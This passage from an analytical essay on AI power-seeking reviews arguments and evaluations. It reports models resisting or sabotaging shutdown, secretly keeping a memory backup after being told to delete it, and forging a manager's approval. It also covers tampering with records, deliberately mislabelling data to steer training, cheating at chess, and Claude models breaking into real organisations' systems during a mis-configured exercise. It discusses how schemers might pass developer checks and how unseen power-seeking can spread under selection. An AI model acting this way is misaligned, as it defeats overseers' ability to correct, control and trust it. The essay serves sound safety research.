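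The video-game agents that ran past the coin after researchers moved it show how the premise can fail. Carlsmith thinks the premise is plausible for a system optimised in training across a wide enough range of circumstances. The hundreds of failures are better evidence about the website agent if they differed in many ways than if most were the same fault.

#### Training against visible power-seeking

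Developers will usually train a system not to take power in ways they can see, and Carlsmith accepts that this weakens the argument. Suppose the website agent went through 1,000 simulated emergencies in training. In 100 of them, taking extra access would have kept the site running, but the trainers penalised the agent whenever they saw it take that access, and it learned not to.

The agent's record now supports the claim that it keeps the website running without taking extra access, rather than the broader claim that it does whatever keeps the website running. But the record also fits the claim that the agent avoids taking extra access *when the trainers can see*. These two patterns differ only in cases where nobody would notice. If the agent sometimes took extra access unnoticed during training, it would have received credit for keeping the site up, and training would have favoured the second,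 more dangerous pattern.

Carlsmith therefore leaves open how far training against observed power-seeking can remove a system's responsiveness to the usefulness of power. He considers this similar to whether training can stop planners from considering plans that involve power. Removing the word "goal" from the argument moves the uncertainty to a different premise but does not reduce it.

#### Wijk's return to agency

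Hjalmar Wijk tried something similar for the whole alignment problem in *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* (2019). Wijk describes AI development as a search through a huge number of possible models for one that passes certain tests. The tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use the model, so the problem is how it will generalise to the rest.

Wijk calls a model's failure in a new situation benign if the model does something random or stupid, because such failures usually have little effect and developers can correct them. A failure is malign if the model generalises competently in a way nobody wanted. In one deliberately contrived example, developers choose a robot because it clears every simulated rubbish dump. At a real dump, it builds self-replicating machines that eat the rubbish and then the rest of the Earth. The robot can do nothing except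 build these machines, so it would be hard to call it a general planner, yet it would take control of more resources than any power-seeking system in history.

Making models generalise better reduces benign failures but may increase malign ones, since both robust and malign behaviour require competence in new situations. Developers therefore need a way to favour robust behaviour over malign behaviour.

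After describing all this without reference to agency, Wijk reintroduces it on the hypothesis that if the search favours simple models and tests them in general enough situations, many of the models that pass will internally maximise expected utility. A model's goal would then be the best guide to how it generalises, because someone who knew the goal could predict the model's behaviour in almost any situation. Wijk concludes that it is probably justified to treat goal-directed systems as the central problem, but doubts that real systems, which have limited computing power, will fit this description so neatly.

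Wijk supports the hypothesis partly with Yudkowsky's coherence argument, which doesn't establish that a system contains a single utility function. Wijk's other reason, that a short optimising procedure can handle many situations, is better, although it may apply only to some kinds of training. In reply to a comment, Wijk also discusses the possibility that developers who penalise models for looking like agents will end up with models that generalise just as broadly but are stranger and harder to understand.

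*Misalignment or misuse?* argues that even an advanced system guided by competing, context-bound habits could seek power dangerously. Training keeps useful habits, and acquiring resources is often useful. This is a good reason not to treat incoherence as a guarantee of safety. But to predict power-seeking in a particular new situation, someone would still have to show that one of the system's habits extends to it.

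### Asking models and watching them

The simplest test is to ask a model whether it would accept more authority or resist losing it, and have a grader score how willing it seems. Researchers can repeat such tests thousands of times at little expense. But the tests measure a model's answers about power, which may differ from its behaviour.

An unreleased Anthropic model showed this difference in 2026. During a security exercise, it had broken into outside systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Researchers later replayed parts of the exercise and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 replies it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Scoring only the stated answers would have made the model look much safer than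 it was.

Other tests put a model in a simulated workplace and score its actions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran several such simulations on models from six developers. Another AI system played the model's colleagues and simulated its tools' responses. Each model went through each of three main scenarios 20 times, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts.

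In one scenario, the model worked at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that its managers then approved. In another, it worked for the founder of a failing company who wanted help hiding a suspicious payment. In the third, it believed that an AI company had published a misleading safety result. The table shows how many of the 20 runs led to each kind of misconduct for five of the models:

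| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so secretly | Tampered with the founder's records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The models' ranking changes with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 interfered with the experiment more often than DeepSeek V4 but never tampered with the records, whereas DeepSeek V4 did so every time. A single score for "misalignment" or for power-seeking would hide this difference.

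These rates don't measure power-seeking, because most of the acts didn't give the model more power. A model that altered the founder's records was usually obeying him. The cases closest to power-seeking were individual examples for which the study gives no rates. When an operator told Gemini 3.1 Pro to shut down gracefully, it published a backup of its memory. After the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly kept another. In a different simulation, after learning that a review might restrict its independence, it made security changes without permission and forged a manager's approval.

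Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for scenarios in which models misbehaved and adjusted those scenarios to particular models. Because the scenarios were chosen partly for their bad results, the rates are little guide to how often the same acts would occur in ordinary work. Twenty runs are also too few to show that misbehaviour is rare, since a model that misbehaved 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of behaving well in all 20.

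A model may also act differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

#### An experiment with a baseline

The study's most informative result comes from an experiment that varied only the stated consequences of an act. Models read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on moral grounds, and had to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always that it had not. Researchers told the models either that the correct label would help train future models *not* to refuse, that it would have the opposite effect, or nothing specific about its effect.

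Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when told that the correct label would train refusals away. Its error rate was 17% when the stated effect was reversed and 28% when researchers didn't mention an effect. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% when the effect was reversed. The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequences must have made the difference.

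Influence over how a company trains its models is a form of power. Mythos Preview used false labels to influence training in an extra 58% of cases compared with the baseline condition, which had no stated effect. The result covers a narrow range of transcripts, because researchers picked ones about surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, topics that Claude models tend to give weight to. Models from other developers mislabelled these transcripts much less often.

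Kenton and colleagues test for agency in the same way, by changing the consequences of an act and seeing whether the system changes what it does. So although the tendency definition doesn't mention goals, a well-controlled test of a tendency can provide evidence of a goal. It is weaker evidence that the goal would appear in another setting, since the false labels don't show what Mythos Preview would do with a password.

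### Resisting shutdown

Researchers often use resistance to shutdown as a stand-in for power-seeking, because a system that stays on keeps its ability to act. In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that same year, found that compliance depended heavily on the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in the following share of runs, with 1,000 runs for each version:

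| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| It received no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Its instructions said in advance that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Its instructions said that shutdown took precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it finished the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had probably been unsure which instruction mattered more. If the models had valued survival for its own sake, the threat of replacement should have increased their resistance, and finishing the maths problems shouldn't have ended it. Gemini also often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

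The figures partly reflect Google DeepMind's strict measure, which counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Palisade found that its clearer instructions didn't eliminate resistance, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own. So "clear instructions" doesn't describe precisely enough when models comply.

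#### What the resistance showed

One commenter on the investigation thought its explanation missed the point. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown because it can't solve maths problems while switched off is following the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. On this view, the explicit instruction showed only that the model gave more weight to obeying, not that the reasoning was absent.

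One of the investigators replied by distinguishing a model that resists shutdown to finish a particular task from one that tends to preserve itself whatever the task. The commenter answered that this difference matters less than it seems. Even if a model received a new goal in every conversation, it could work out each time that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve that goal. The model could then seek power consistently across conversations without keeping any goal from one to the next.

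The investigator agreed that this worry was coherent but thought people would have a good remedy. If instructions determine a model's goal in each conversation, people can also instruct it to always allow shutdown. An unwanted goal fixed by training would be much harder to override. The commenter doubted that instructions could anticipate every harmful way of pursuing a goal.

Both sides of this disagreement could accept that, in the experiment, Gemini failed to comply immediately in 16% of runs with the first instruction and in none with the clearer one. They differ about what models will do with longer tasks and more ambitious goals, which the experiment didn't test.

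#### Desserts and chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a comparison that could separate confusion from anything specific to shutdown. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would consider it dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues argue that wavering between a maths task and an instruction to shut down may be the same behaviour, described in a more frightening way.

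Suppose a model disobeys an ambiguous instruction about shutdown 16% of the time. If it also disobeys an equally ambiguous instruction about desserts 16% of the time, it has no special tendency to resist shutdown relative to that baseline. If it disobeys the dessert instruction only 4% of the time, something other than ambiguity is needed to explain the remaining 12 percentage points. An operator who wants to turn the model off faces the same 16% rate of disobedience in both cases, but the comparison helps predict whether clearer instructions will reduce it.

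More broadly, they object that many studies compare models only with perfect behaviour, which even a harmless system would sometimes fall short of by chance. They liken this to research on chimpanzees in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by accident. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

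Similar problems affect a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to cheat, since it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Such moves could simply have been bad ones. A behavioural definition loses its main advantage if researchers have to guess at a model's intentions to apply it.

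### Four real incidents

Researchers can't choose the situations in a real incident. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an isolated exercise, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic initially interpreted the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the real targets were simulated.

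In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised that interpretation. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database. Researchers showed other copies of the same model the evidence Mythos 5 had encountered, one piece at a time. Those copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1%.

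Replaying the incidents with altered evidence showed that similar acts had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and about 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved reading rather than changing anything. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had known that the company was real but assumed that it had permission.

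By contrast, moderate evidence that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might cause harm but didn't make it stop. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time three turns later.

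By the tendency definition, both models sought power in these incidents, because they gained access that a system staying within the exercise would not have had. Their runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a model can evidently pursue access for a long time for no purpose beyond its task. The replays show what would have made each model stop, which the definition leaves out. A company that had seen only the break-ins might have given both models more evidence that their targets were real, but this would have done almost nothing to restrain Opus 4.7.

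The incidents also show how much the choice of situations matters. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as the four, which involved seven runs in total. That is fewer than two runs per hundred million, although most of the transcripts probably came from situations with no opportunity for such an attack. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

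Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the danger because none of them combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added such a test, and expects that its tests still have other gaps.

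## Can selection produce power-seeking in systems without goals?

Selection can produce a tendency to gain power without a goal. If variants of a system that gain or keep resources last longer or spread further than others, they will become common, even if none of them represents gaining resources as an aim. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke behaves this way because flukes that did so left more descendants, not because it plans to get into a cow.

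### A 5% advantage

Suppose companies run many copies of a language-model agent, and 1% of the copies have a habit of saving every password they come across. These copies finish their jobs slightly faster, so in each round of copying their number grows 5% faster than that of the others. Their share after t rounds is:

share = p × g^t / (p × g^t + 1 − p)

Here p is the starting share, 0.01, and g is the relative growth per round, 1.05. The habit spreads to about 10% of copies after 50 rounds, 57% after 100 and 99% after 200. The calculation includes nothing about what the agent is trying to do, and the habit could be as simple as a line of code that writes passwords to a file.

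The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for this kind of change: variants must differ, later versions must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must survive or multiply more than others. The resemblance matters as much as the advantage. If copies with the habit multiplied 5% more than the rest, but 5% of them lost it in every round, their number relative to the rest would change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, per round, and the habit would slowly disappear.

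Three processes might meet these conditions for AI systems:

| Process | What varies | What later versions inherit | What determines which variants last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Habits and other patterns inside a model | The weights from the previous update | Reward |
| Choice of models | Models and the software around them | Weights, data and designs | Developers, companies and users |
| Copying by the systems themselves | Copies with different code, weights or instructions | Whatever each copy passes on | Access to computers and escape from removal |

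Training is an unusual case because it adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among many individuals. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a single training run to an organism's development, and applies evolutionary theory only to whole models and their successors. But training does strengthen some behaviors and weaken others, so it counts as selection in the broad sense. It can strengthen a behavior only after that behavior appears, so a model that never tries a rewarded behavior may never learn it.

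*Choice of models* fits the conditions more closely. Developers build new models from old ones, and customers abandon those that perform badly. Traits can also spread through what people write about models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney could reach other models without a plan to do so, because people found it interesting enough to write about.

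Copying by the systems themselves has the least evidence. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. Selection can't favour some copies over others if they are all identical.

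Much simpler programs show what could happen if copies did vary. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites about half that length soon evolved, which had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. A program that small has no representation of an aim. Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce resource-grabbing without goals, though it doesn't show how likely this is among commercial AI systems.

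### Where goals return

Accounts of selection in AI often start without assuming goals but reintroduce them later. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes "influence-seeking" patterns, such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. Once some policies understand the world, one that seeks influence will also score well, because doing what trainers reward is a good way to get influence. If trainers then give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting it.

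Christiano didn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Instrumental convergence makes them easy to find, but training changes successful policies gradually, so it might establish the intended behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

The influence-seeking policies Christiano describes have goals, so selection explains only how they spread. His argument doesn't require a unified system, since he thinks the worry is the same whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents. His prediction does depend on goals, because he expects influence-seekers to behave well only until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A system with a simple habit of saving passwords would save them whether or not people could still recover.

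Hendrycks's account depends even less on goals. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. In his simplest example, one AI system is easy to switch off, and another is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will switch off the first more often, so more systems like the second will remain, even if neither has goals.

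But Hendrycks also expects AI systems to persuade their overseers to give them more freedom and to anticipate attempts to contain them, both of which require planning. His account can explain why a trait spreads without referring to goals, but much of his explanation for why people couldn't then remove it depends on them.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply selection within a single model. They use "cognitive pattern" for any computation in a model that affects its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees. Training strengthens patterns whose actions earn reward. Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour actions they predict will lead to a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris, like Dennett, treat a motivation as a way of predicting behaviour.

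In the simplest version of their model, three kinds of motivation could do equally well in training:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to keep their influence over the model's behaviour once people are using it.
- *Schemers* want something further off, such as a world with more paperclips, and try to do well in training because this will help them get it.
- *Kludges* combine many narrow motivations, such as passing coding tests and flattering users, that together earn a high reward.

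A kludge could include a motivation to gather resources during coding tasks without including any long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris think varied training would work against very narrow kludges, because such kludges don't include a suitable habit for each new task. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motivations may be enough to do well in training. Schemers don't need one constant goal either. Claude 3 Opus schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid causing harm in others.

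All three can behave identically in training, so selection doesn't determine which one developers get. But once the model is in use, a schemer that wants long-term power might disable oversight, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently, according to the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026). Goals are relevant here as competing hypotheses about what training has produced. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

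### Wolves and spaniels

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Some fighting dogs are vicious because their breeders wanted them to be. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and people still control it for AI systems. Boudry and Friederich therefore think Hendrycks starts from conditions that any selection satisfies and draws a conclusion that holds only for *blind* selection, where no intelligent agent does the choosing.

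Hendrycks replies that competition weakens people's control. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, but developers gave up this transparency for the better performance of deep learning. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made flying safer, because airlines with bad safety records lose passengers. Passengers notice crashes, but a company may not notice that its repair agent has kept a few passwords, especially if the agent works faster as a result.

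Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they find the comparison with animals too reassuring. Breeding cows for milk and sheep for wool didn't make the animals harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that let people control animals.

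In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that know people can switch them off. Boudry has a better answer to the objection that thousands of users and hobbyists now shape AI systems for their own purposes: medieval farmers didn't coordinate their breeding either, and they produced many kinds of dog rather than one dominant kind.

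People can also breed traits they don't want. Crop breeders have sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes, and AI developers know even less about how changing a model will affect its behaviour. Müller and colleagues add that developers judge complex systems by how they behave in tests, which may never trigger a rare but catastrophic failure. Human control over reproduction makes power-seeking less likely to spread, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will notice when it does.

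### Removing what developers can see

Developers select against power-seeking when they find it. In the password example, removing about 5% of the copies with the habit in each round would cancel their advantage. Removing 10% would nearly eliminate the habit within 100 rounds.

But suppose one in a hundred of those copies happens to save passwords where developers don't look. This hidden version starts at 0.01% of all copies and keeps its 5% advantage. It makes up about 1% of copies after 100 rounds and about 64% after 200, even though no copy has tried to hide anything. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry agrees that trying to eradicate AI systems reproducing in the wild would favour those best at surviving eradication.

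Developers have an advantage over antibiotics because they can change where they look for problems and can withdraw every copy of a model after one bad incident. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that copies with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail together. It uses a model in which selection favours the variant with the highest long-run growth rate.

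The variant with the highest average growth may not be the one that spreads most in the long run. Suppose a variant's numbers grow by 10% in nine rounds out of ten but fall by 70% in the other, when developers discover that it has been seizing power. Its growth averages 2% per round, but after ten rounds it has only 1.1^9 × 0.3, or about 71%, of the copies it started with. If its rivals' numbers stay the same, it will eventually die out, so seizing power recklessly can be a poor way to spread.

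Developers' checks may also change which kinds of system survive. For example, developers can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues only reward will accept and be detected, but a schemer may refuse so that people keep using it. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect such checks to work less well against competent schemers. If they are right, selection against visible power-seeking could preserve the forms that depend most on goals.

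Boudry and Friederich object that a system would deceive its developers to protect itself only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. They are right that selection doesn't explain where the first schemer comes from. But a single rare variant would be enough for selection to act on, and it could arise by chance or because its goal happened to be correlated with reward.

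### Spreading without intelligence

Carlsmith sets aside computer viruses and pathogens because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. One reply is that a system can cause lasting trouble without either. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and bacteria became resistant to antibiotics without understanding them.

Carlsmith's distinction still matters because bacteria can't prepare for a drug that no bacterium has met, although some may be resistant by luck, while a planner could read about a new security measure and work out how to avoid it before anyone used it. Hackers and security experts have been competing for decades, as Boudry points out, and no virus has taken over every computer. Selection alone could make an AI system very hard to remove, but to disempower humanity, such a system would probably also need to be good at planning, or people would have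 to hand it control.

### Is a selected function a kind of seeking?

Gardeners say that roots seek water. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's 1984 proposal that a thing's purpose can come from its history gives one way to defend this kind of language. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, just as someone can seek water without finding any.

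Suppose an agent picks whichever of two passwords gives wider access. If this habit survived training because wider access made repairs quicker, its function is to gain access. But if training favoured picking the first password on the list, and the one with wider access usually came first, the access is a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by training another copy on randomly ordered lists and checking whether it still came to prefer the password with wider access.

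Calling the first habit "access-seeking" is reasonable if the phrase means only that the habit exists because it gained access in the past. It doesn't follow that the agent will find new ways to gain access. A frog's habit of snapping at small moving objects has the function of catching flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. An agent's habit may be triggered just as easily in situations where it gains no access. If a new variant takes over a network on its first run, doing so is not its selected function, because no earlier success explains why the variant exists.

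Boudry and Friederich raise a different doubt, because they find talk of selfish genes useful mainly when no intelligent agent does the selecting. With cocker spaniels, for example, it's simpler to say that breeders like cute dogs than that the dogs' genes manipulate people by producing cute puppies. Their argument works for traits that people choose deliberately, but less well for an agent's habit of saving passwords, because a customer who wants quick repairs may keep choosing agents with this habit without knowing about it.

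Selection applies differently to the four test cases. A spark from one forest fire can start another, but the new fire's behaviour depends on its own fuel and wind, not on anything it inherited, so fires don't evolve to seek anything. Computer viruses that only make exact copies of themselves don't evolve either. But some viruses alter their own code, and virus writers modify versions that escaped detection, so evading detection can become a selected function over many versions.

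Developers of chess engines keep the versions that win most often, so a tendency to control the centre of the board can have the function of winning games. No version has survived because it obtained more electricity, so this history gives no reason to expect power-seeking away from the board. The language-model agent seeks access in the thin sense if earlier gains explain why it has the habit. A habit can have a function even if it appears only under short deadlines, so the agent doesn't have to gain access on every job. The habit has to persist from one version to the next, but the agent's other goals and habits can be inconsistent to any degree.

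### Losing power when no AI system seeks it

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way for humans to lose power that requires even less of AI systems. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people get their money by working. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour. If AI systems did most of the work, much of that money would go elsewhere. States also depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

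Selection acts here mainly on companies and institutions. A company that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Thousands of companies might follow the one in the earlier example, which gave its payroll to an agent and dismissed everyone who could run payroll. Humans might stay rich for a long time while losing influence over decisions, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

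This scenario has its own assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Competition also doesn't always eliminate the more cautious company, since governments can require every company to take the same precautions, such as safety checks for airlines. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence the rules. How far they would succeed depends on politics, not on whether AI systems have coherent goals.

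## Does the term "power-seeking" make AI seem more dangerous?

Someone who opens a savings account is seeking power under the definition used in this debate, because money helps with many aims. In everyday speech, though, people usually reserve the phrase for ambitious politicians and domineering managers. Carlsmith acknowledges that people associate many forms of power-seeking with greed, ambition and "voraciousness". The definition includes none of these, but a reader may still picture a machine that wants to dominate people. Experiments so far have found that humanlike wording has little immediate effect on readers' opinions of AI, but none tested the term "power-seeking".

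### The same claim in different words

Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might mislead people less, because an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. The term doesn't suggest ambition, but it still contains the word "seeking", so anyone who doubts that an incoherent system can seek power has the same reason to doubt that it can seek options. It may also sound too harmless. A traveller who buys a refundable ticket is seeking options without stopping anyone else from travelling, whereas an agent that changes the passwords on a server gains options by taking them away from engineers.

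Avoiding both terms makes it easier to see what a claim about risk depends on. Here are two versions of a claim about a language-model agent:

- The agent sought power over the company's network during a repair, so it will resist when engineers try to remove it.
- The agent gained control of 40 computers it didn't need during a repair, so it will resist when engineers try to remove it.

The first version sounds like an explanation, because people who seek power usually resist losing it. In the second, a step is obviously missing. Some conclusions survive the change of wording better than others:

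| Conclusion | Does it follow from the second description? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could now do more damage | Yes, while it keeps the access | A list of what the 40 computers control |
| It will take extra access on similar jobs | No | Records of similar jobs |
| It will look for another way in if someone blocks it | No | Tests in which someone blocks it |
| It will resist removal | No | Tests in which someone tries to remove it |
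| It enjoys having control over people | No | Evidence about its motives, which the argument for risk doesn't need |

Any of these conclusions could still be true. The plainer wording only stops the label from standing in for the evidence.

### Suggestive names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this worry in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Naming code by its purpose is usually good practice, because a programmer who calls a routine "calculate tax" knows what calculating tax involves and can check whether the routine does it. But nobody knew how to write a program that understands, so a researcher who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what he needed to show. McDermott thought the name would mislead the researcher himself most.

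He recommended giving the loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then trying to convince people that it implements some part of understanding. Another solution was to name it after its mechanism, as in NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. According to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later borrowed his phrase "wishful mnemonics" for one of the fallacies she finds in people's thinking about AI.

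Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) applies McDermott's warning to AI safety. A later version, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, lists "power-seeking" among its suspect terms, along with "agents", "reward" and "utility". Turner was the lead author of the theorems about optimal policies and power, so he was criticising vocabulary he had used himself. He accepts that some of these terms are useful but thinks they still distort people's reasoning, and he advises replacing them, at least in private thought.

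Many commenters on *Dreams of AI alignment* agreed that the terms were suggestive, but some disputed Turner's further claim that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "subtle word games". One test case was Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI system trained with rewards might eventually stage an uprising to get more of them. Turner thought this argument relied heavily on the word "reward", which sounds like something the system must want. A commenter replied that the argument would work just as well if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

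They disagreed about the result, but substitution is a good test for "power-seeking" too. The claim that power is useful passes easily, since money and computers help with most goals whatever anyone calls them. Predictions about a particular system often fail, because they relied on the word "seeking" to imply a motive that nobody had established.

Another commenter warned that replacing a vague word with a technical phrase can make people think they understand something when they don't. For example, calling a system "trained by reinforcement learning" instead of "an agent" doesn't explain what agency is. A third commenter preferred to ask for an example. Someone who claims that powerful optimisers will want to take over the world might describe an AI system that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and therefore uses every resource it can find. A sceptic can then say which part is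 implausible, such as the assumption that the system wants anything.

### Does the argument project human traits onto machines?

Some critics think the idea that AI systems will seek power is mistaken, not just the term. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that no law requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors", and offered women as an example of advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems will not share. In 2016 the essayist Maciej Ceglowski described Bostrom's list of instrumental goals as a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that Silicon Valley's believers in AI seemed to be following themselves.

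Carlsmith answers that the argument starts from the usefulness of power for achieving objectives, not from the claim that humans seek it. That usefulness doesn't depend on who has the objectives or how they evolved. He also thinks people seem uninterested in power partly because it is hard to get. Most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

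He gives an example that involves no human ambition. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away a ramp they had no use for, because the seekers could use it to climb over their walls. This is good evidence that control of resources can emerge without a human evolutionary history, but weaker evidence about systems in general, because the game was competitive and the designers apparently wanted to see whether the agents would learn to use tools.

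Carlsmith takes a stronger version of Zador and LeCun's point more seriously. No one was steering evolution toward creatures that don't seek power, whereas AI developers can try to train systems that don't. If that turns out to be easy, the usefulness of power will matter much less.

Carlsmith's answer also starts with a system that already plans in pursuit of objectives. A critic could say that the real anthropomorphism is attributing objectives to the system. The charge then becomes the objection about coherence, and answering it requires evidence about that system. Neither side needs to suppose that the system is malicious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, who considers AI systems so alien that calling them good or evil doesn't really make sense, but still worries that they can threaten and persuade people.

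### Experiments on wording

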